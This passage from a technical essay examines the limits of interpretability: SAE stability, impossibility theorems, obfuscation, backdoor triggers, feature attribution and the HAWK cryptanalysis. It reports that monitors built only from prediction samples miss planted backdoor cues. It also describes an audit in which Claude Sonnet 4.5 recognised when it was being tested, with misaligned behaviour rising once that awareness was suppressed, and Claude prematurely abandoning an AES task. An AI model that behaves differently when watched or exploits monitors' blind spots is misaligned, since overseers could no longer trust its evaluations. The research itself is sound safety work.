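Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff reason that the SAE now follows the model closely, so the remaining instability probably comes from the model. As evidence, they report that the model's next-word prediction changes for 21% of the paraphrases that differ by one word.

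The 21% comes from real paraphrases, whereas the certificate has to hold for every point in the box. If two paraphrases differ in all 768 coordinates, their box has 2^768 corners, or about 10^231, and only two of them are activations of those sentences. The retrained SAE averaged 13.9 active features on the original sentence, but about 5,569 could be active somewhere in the box. The attacks search the same boxes, so they may also find activations that no sentence produces.

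The figure of two or three is also only a lower bound. The certificate compares a feature's lowest possible value with the highest possible values of the others, even if no single activation produces them all, and covers the feature only if fewer than 20 others could outrank it. For the original SAE, the certified number was lower still. Yet when one word changed, the attacks left an average overlap of 0.27 even in the worst layer, or about eight or nine of the 20 features, far more than the certificate guaranteed.

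The score also does not suit the retrained SAE. With only 13.9 active features on average, about six of the top 20 are inactive, so the ranking of those six means nothing for interpretation. This problem cannot explain the original SAE's low score, because that SAE had about 74 active features.

A comparison of two tools on the same model provides a more direct test. If the model alone caused the instability, SAEs and transcoders should be about equally unstable. The scores below are the average overlaps that remained after an attack when one word changed. Overlap here is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either list:

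| Model | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On GPT-2, about 11 of the top 20 SAE features survived, compared with nearly 18 transcoder features. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was more stable. The choice of tool therefore matters a great deal, at least for these two models. The comparison is imperfect because SAEs and transcoders reproduce different parts of the computation. It also doesn't show which tool is more accurate, since a feature that is always on would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

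Other evidence suggests that the model is not the only cause. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token of a prompt to disrupt its SAE features as much as possible. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 9B, only about 20–30% of the original features remained. They then used linear probes to check whether the raw activations still showed a broad property of the prompt, such as whether a request was harmful. Across three models and four datasets, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before the change.

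The model had therefore kept this information while the SAE's description changed. Each probe tested only one broad property, so finer details in the activations may have changed too. Ordinary synonyms affected the SAE much less. About 70% of the features remained, and none of the strongest features that Li and colleagues tracked switched off.

The model's fragility may contribute to the instability, but Ladner and Althoff's evidence does not show that it explains all the instability that remains after retraining. A better test would use only real paraphrases and compare those that change the model's predictions with those that don't. It should measure those changes using the full output probabilities, because the top prediction can flip when two words are almost tied. If the features are just as unstable when the probabilities barely change, the SAE is the more likely cause.

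### A sequence for diagnosing a failure

A researcher whose method has missed something could proceed in this order:

1. Run the method on a random baseline. If the score is just as good, choose a different score before looking for a cause.
2. Vary the settings and try a second method. If an affordable method finds the structure, the original tool was too weak.
3. If every method fails, plant similar structure and test them again. If they find it there, the real network may not contain it, or may store it differently.
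4. If they miss the planted structure, score the right answer with the method's own objective. If it scores worse than the method's answer, change the objective or its settings.
5. Otherwise, replace one part of the method at a time with the right answer, then try smaller hints, to find out which part fails.
6. Add data, and then add new kinds of data or interventions. If several answers still fit equally well, treat the failure as an information limit and report all of them.
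7. If the data do determine the answer, measure how the best method's computation grows with the size of the problem. If it grows steeply, look for a reduction that produces realistic cases.
8. If there is no such reduction, report which methods failed and at what sizes, and leave the cause open.

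## Should limits on interpretability be stated as impossibility results?

When researchers run into a limit, they can report which methods failed, or they can try to prove an impossibility result, a theorem that no method of a certain kind can achieve a certain goal. Such a theorem can save years of wasted work, but people tend to forget that it holds only under certain conditions.

### Knowing which demand to drop

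Some impossibility theorems prove that several reasonable demands conflict, so researchers can choose which one to give up. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of a model's input features by importance when some features carry almost the same information. For example, one bank model may predict defaults from applicants' income, and another may predict them just as accurately from the tax they paid. A ranking is faithful if it puts the feature the model relies on above the other, stable if it is the same for both models, and complete if it never leaves two features tied. No ranking can be all three. A researcher can give up completeness by reporting a tie, or give up stability by ranking each model separately.

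A theorem can also show that a test can't certify what people want it to. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, asked how many labelled examples a tester needs to certify that a network computes a target function exactly. For some networks of threshold units, one spare unit can make this number exponential in the number of inputs. The spare unit might change the output for just one combination of inputs, and only testing that combination would reveal the change. Accepting a small error rate leaves many failures undetected. A network with 100 on-off inputs that is wrong on one combination in a million is wrong on about 10^24 combinations.

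*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) is unusually clear about which monitors its theorem covers. A monitor that judges a model before deployment from samples of its predictions cannot detect a planted cue that never appears in the clean data. The theorem does not cover monitors that inspect the model's structure or detectors that check inputs after deployment. A company that can only query a model therefore learns what its tests cannot certify and what further access to ask for.

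### Program obfuscation

In cryptography, an impossibility theorem redirected research on obfuscators, which are programs that make other programs unreadable. The most ambitious goal was a "virtual black box", rewritten code from which someone can efficiently work out only what they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

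Two small programs show the main idea of the proof. Program C contains two secret 100-bit strings, α and β. It outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both can distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0 by feeding it to D and checking whether the output is 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code. Someone who can only run the programs would have to guess a 100-bit secret to do the same. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

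Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", but it showed which requirement to drop. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated. An obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve this by always outputting the alphabetically first circuit of that size that computes the function. They saw only slight reason to hope that an efficient obfuscator existed. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) constructed one in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, assuming that four problems are hard. One of these is a version of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a large prime.

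The 2001 theorem limits how well a program's workings can be hidden. Anyone can quickly recover the source code of the programs in its proof from any program that computes the same function, so the theorem is no evidence that neural networks are hard to interpret. The weaker form of obfuscation is more relevant, because Christiano and colleagues used it to prove that no efficient defender can detect triggers in arbitrary circuits. The claims that obfuscation is impossible and that it can defeat inspection can both be true, because they use different definitions of obfuscation.

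### Limits on a method and limits on a problem

Impossibility results can mislead when their premises do not match practice. Training even a three-neuron network is NP-complete, yet developers train far larger ones. The hardness proofs for circuits use networks that encode graphs. The description-length theorems rule out only explanations that are at once short, exact and complete.

People can also mistake a theorem about one class of methods for a theorem about the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each input feature a score for a single decision, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan refusal. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the model's output f(x) with its average output on some baseline inputs. Both are complete in a different sense from a complete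 ranking, because their scores add up to this difference:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f on the baseline.

Both are also linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two models each take a single feature, whose baseline value is 0 and current value is 1. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 when the feature is 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at the current value. Both models' outputs are 1 higher at the current value than at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But raising the feature slightly above its current value increases A's output and reduces B's, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell in which direction the output will change.

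The general theorem covers any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs. Let specificity be the lowest chance of correctly recognising an increasing model, and sensitivity the lowest chance of correctly recognising a decreasing one. For every complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a coin flip also achieves. The same holds for other questions about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a feature affects the output at all.

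This is a worst-case result, but experiments on trained networks agreed with its prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The theorem does not explain this result for the simpler methods because it does not cover them.

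The same paper proves that a direct method can answer one of these questions. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a researcher can run the model at n random values of the feature. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit, the feature varies over a range δ, and the researcher wants to detect a change of ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects the change with probability

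1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. The impossibility theorem still holds for models with this limit on their rate of change, so the scores fail on a question that a few runs can answer. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that "the goals of interpretability are not impossible to achieve".

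The direct method needs far more runs when many features can change together. With ten features, the 40% chance falls to 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, and the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect the change 90% of the time. With 100 features, it would need more than 10^40. The paper shows that no method that only runs the model can do much better in the worst case, though one that reads the weights might.

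A researcher can tell which kind of limit a theorem establishes by checking whether the proof uses any property of the method beyond the information it receives and the computation it performs. Such properties include completeness, linearity and reliance on averages, the last of which made the hidden parity look hard until Gaussian elimination solved it.

### When a hardness assumption weakens

Most complexity barriers depend on unproved assumptions, and an assumption can weaken without failing completely. HAWK, for example, is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It disguises a highly regular lattice with a transformation, and it is secure only if attackers cannot efficiently recognise that lattice.

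One way to attack HAWK is to find an automorphism, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found one that broke HAWK's original hardness assumption, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that knowing a suitable automorphism would halve the scheme's bits of security. They thought it plausible that no other easy-to-find automorphisms would break the amended assumption. In May 2026, NIST still described HAWK's assumptions as "relatively novel" (quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

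Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a usable automorphism in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. This cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 to 2^38. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, calculate that the work falls from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

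The attack showed that the designers had overestimated how quickly the work of breaking HAWK grows with key size. It still takes exponential time, so it did not show that the underlying problem is easy. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove most of HAWK's advantage in efficiency. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), co-designer Léo Ducas says that the design was less secure than hoped, but that the mathematics behind it had not failed. The security assumption behind SIKE, an earlier candidate for a different NIST standard, failed more completely, and an attack broke SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

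*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that the HAWK attack combined known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It also argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The same caution applies to limits on interpretability that depend on cryptographic assumptions. Non-identifiability and counting arguments are safer because they do not depend on any computation being hard, so a faster algorithm cannot overturn them.

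Naming the assumption makes it easier to see what a new result affects. Straznickas and Weis could immediately state that their attack does not transfer to Falcon, a related scheme, and which variants of HAWK would escape it. Statements about neural networks do not always name their assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers complete verifiers, which always settle whether a network has a given property. Its proposition states that, for some networks, every complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case, and calls this "a barrier of the problem class". The proposition names no assumption, although an unconditional proof would settle P versus NP, so a reader cannot tell whether the result needs only P ≠ NP or something stronger.

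Believing without proof that something is impossible can also stop useful work. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude ended its early runs by saying there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking, Claude found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200–800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

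### Views on how much is possible

Some of the strongest scepticism about interpretability does not rest on a theorem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by tracing their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air. They add that a model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, is unlikely to capture its behaviour. They also list methods that disappointed after initial excitement. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed in one case when researchers randomised some of the network's layers.

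These arguments make a short and complete explanation unlikely, but they are much weaker against partial explanations. The disappointing record of existing methods also doesn't show whether the problem is hard or the tools are weak. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail. That advice could be right even if full understanding is possible, because it requires only that success be unlikely. They prefer representation engineering, which studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons.

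Supporters of the field also rely on unproved claims. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but defends trying because the payoff would be large. One reader replied that even a single perfect answer about a model requires all of its detail, because hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer. This is too strong as a general claim, since in the decision trees that Christiano and colleagues studied, a defender can detect a trigger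 almost every time by looking at one path. Nobody knows how many safety questions about language models have a similar shortcut.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to limit the effect of hidden detail without examining all of it. They propose adapting renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to average out fine detail while preserving large-scale behaviour. They want to guarantee that changing only the detail left out of a simplified description of a network cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than ε. They write that current tools cannot guarantee anything about the detail those tools miss. They expect rigorous results first in toy models, and they think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict one. Only some physical systems separate into scales this way, and it is an open question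 whether neural networks do.

Other researchers no longer aim for full understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recommends working on specific safety problems and measuring progress with practical tests. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

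Google DeepMind's team considers near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" but does not rule it out. Its approach would make sense whether or not someone proved a limit. But a partial tool still leaves uncertainty that matters for certification. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour could have been higher than 8%.

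### A form for stating a limit

A clear statement of a limit needs six items. The table applies them to the claim by Hendrycks and Hiscott that a paragraph is unlikely to explain a terabyte-sized model:

| Item | What to specify | The claim, restated |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the method must produce | A text from which a fixed program can compute the network's outputs |
| Access | What the researcher can see or change | Everything, including the weights |
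| Resources | Limits on data, computation or length | At most 1,000 bytes of text, with unlimited time to find it |
| Success criterion | How accurate the result must be, and on which inputs | Correct on every input |
| Class of networks | Which networks the limit covers | Networks that have memorised 10,000 random coin flips |
| Assumptions | What the proof takes for granted | The flips are fair, and someone fixed the program before making them |

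The restated claim has a short proof. There are fewer than 2^8001 texts of at most 1,000 bytes, and the program can produce at most one sequence of flips from each. There are 2^10000 possible sequences, so the chance that even one of these texts works is less than 1 in 10^600. Language models have memorised far more than 10,000 bits of unpredictable facts, so a similar limit very probably applies to them, although nobody can prove this for a particular model.

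"Impossible" is a fair word here because the proof does not assume that any problem is hard to compute. The circuit theorems do, so an accurate wording for them would be "no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP." The restated claim is much narrower than the original because it does not rule out a longer text, a text that is occasionally wrong, or a one-paragraph account of how the model performs a single task.
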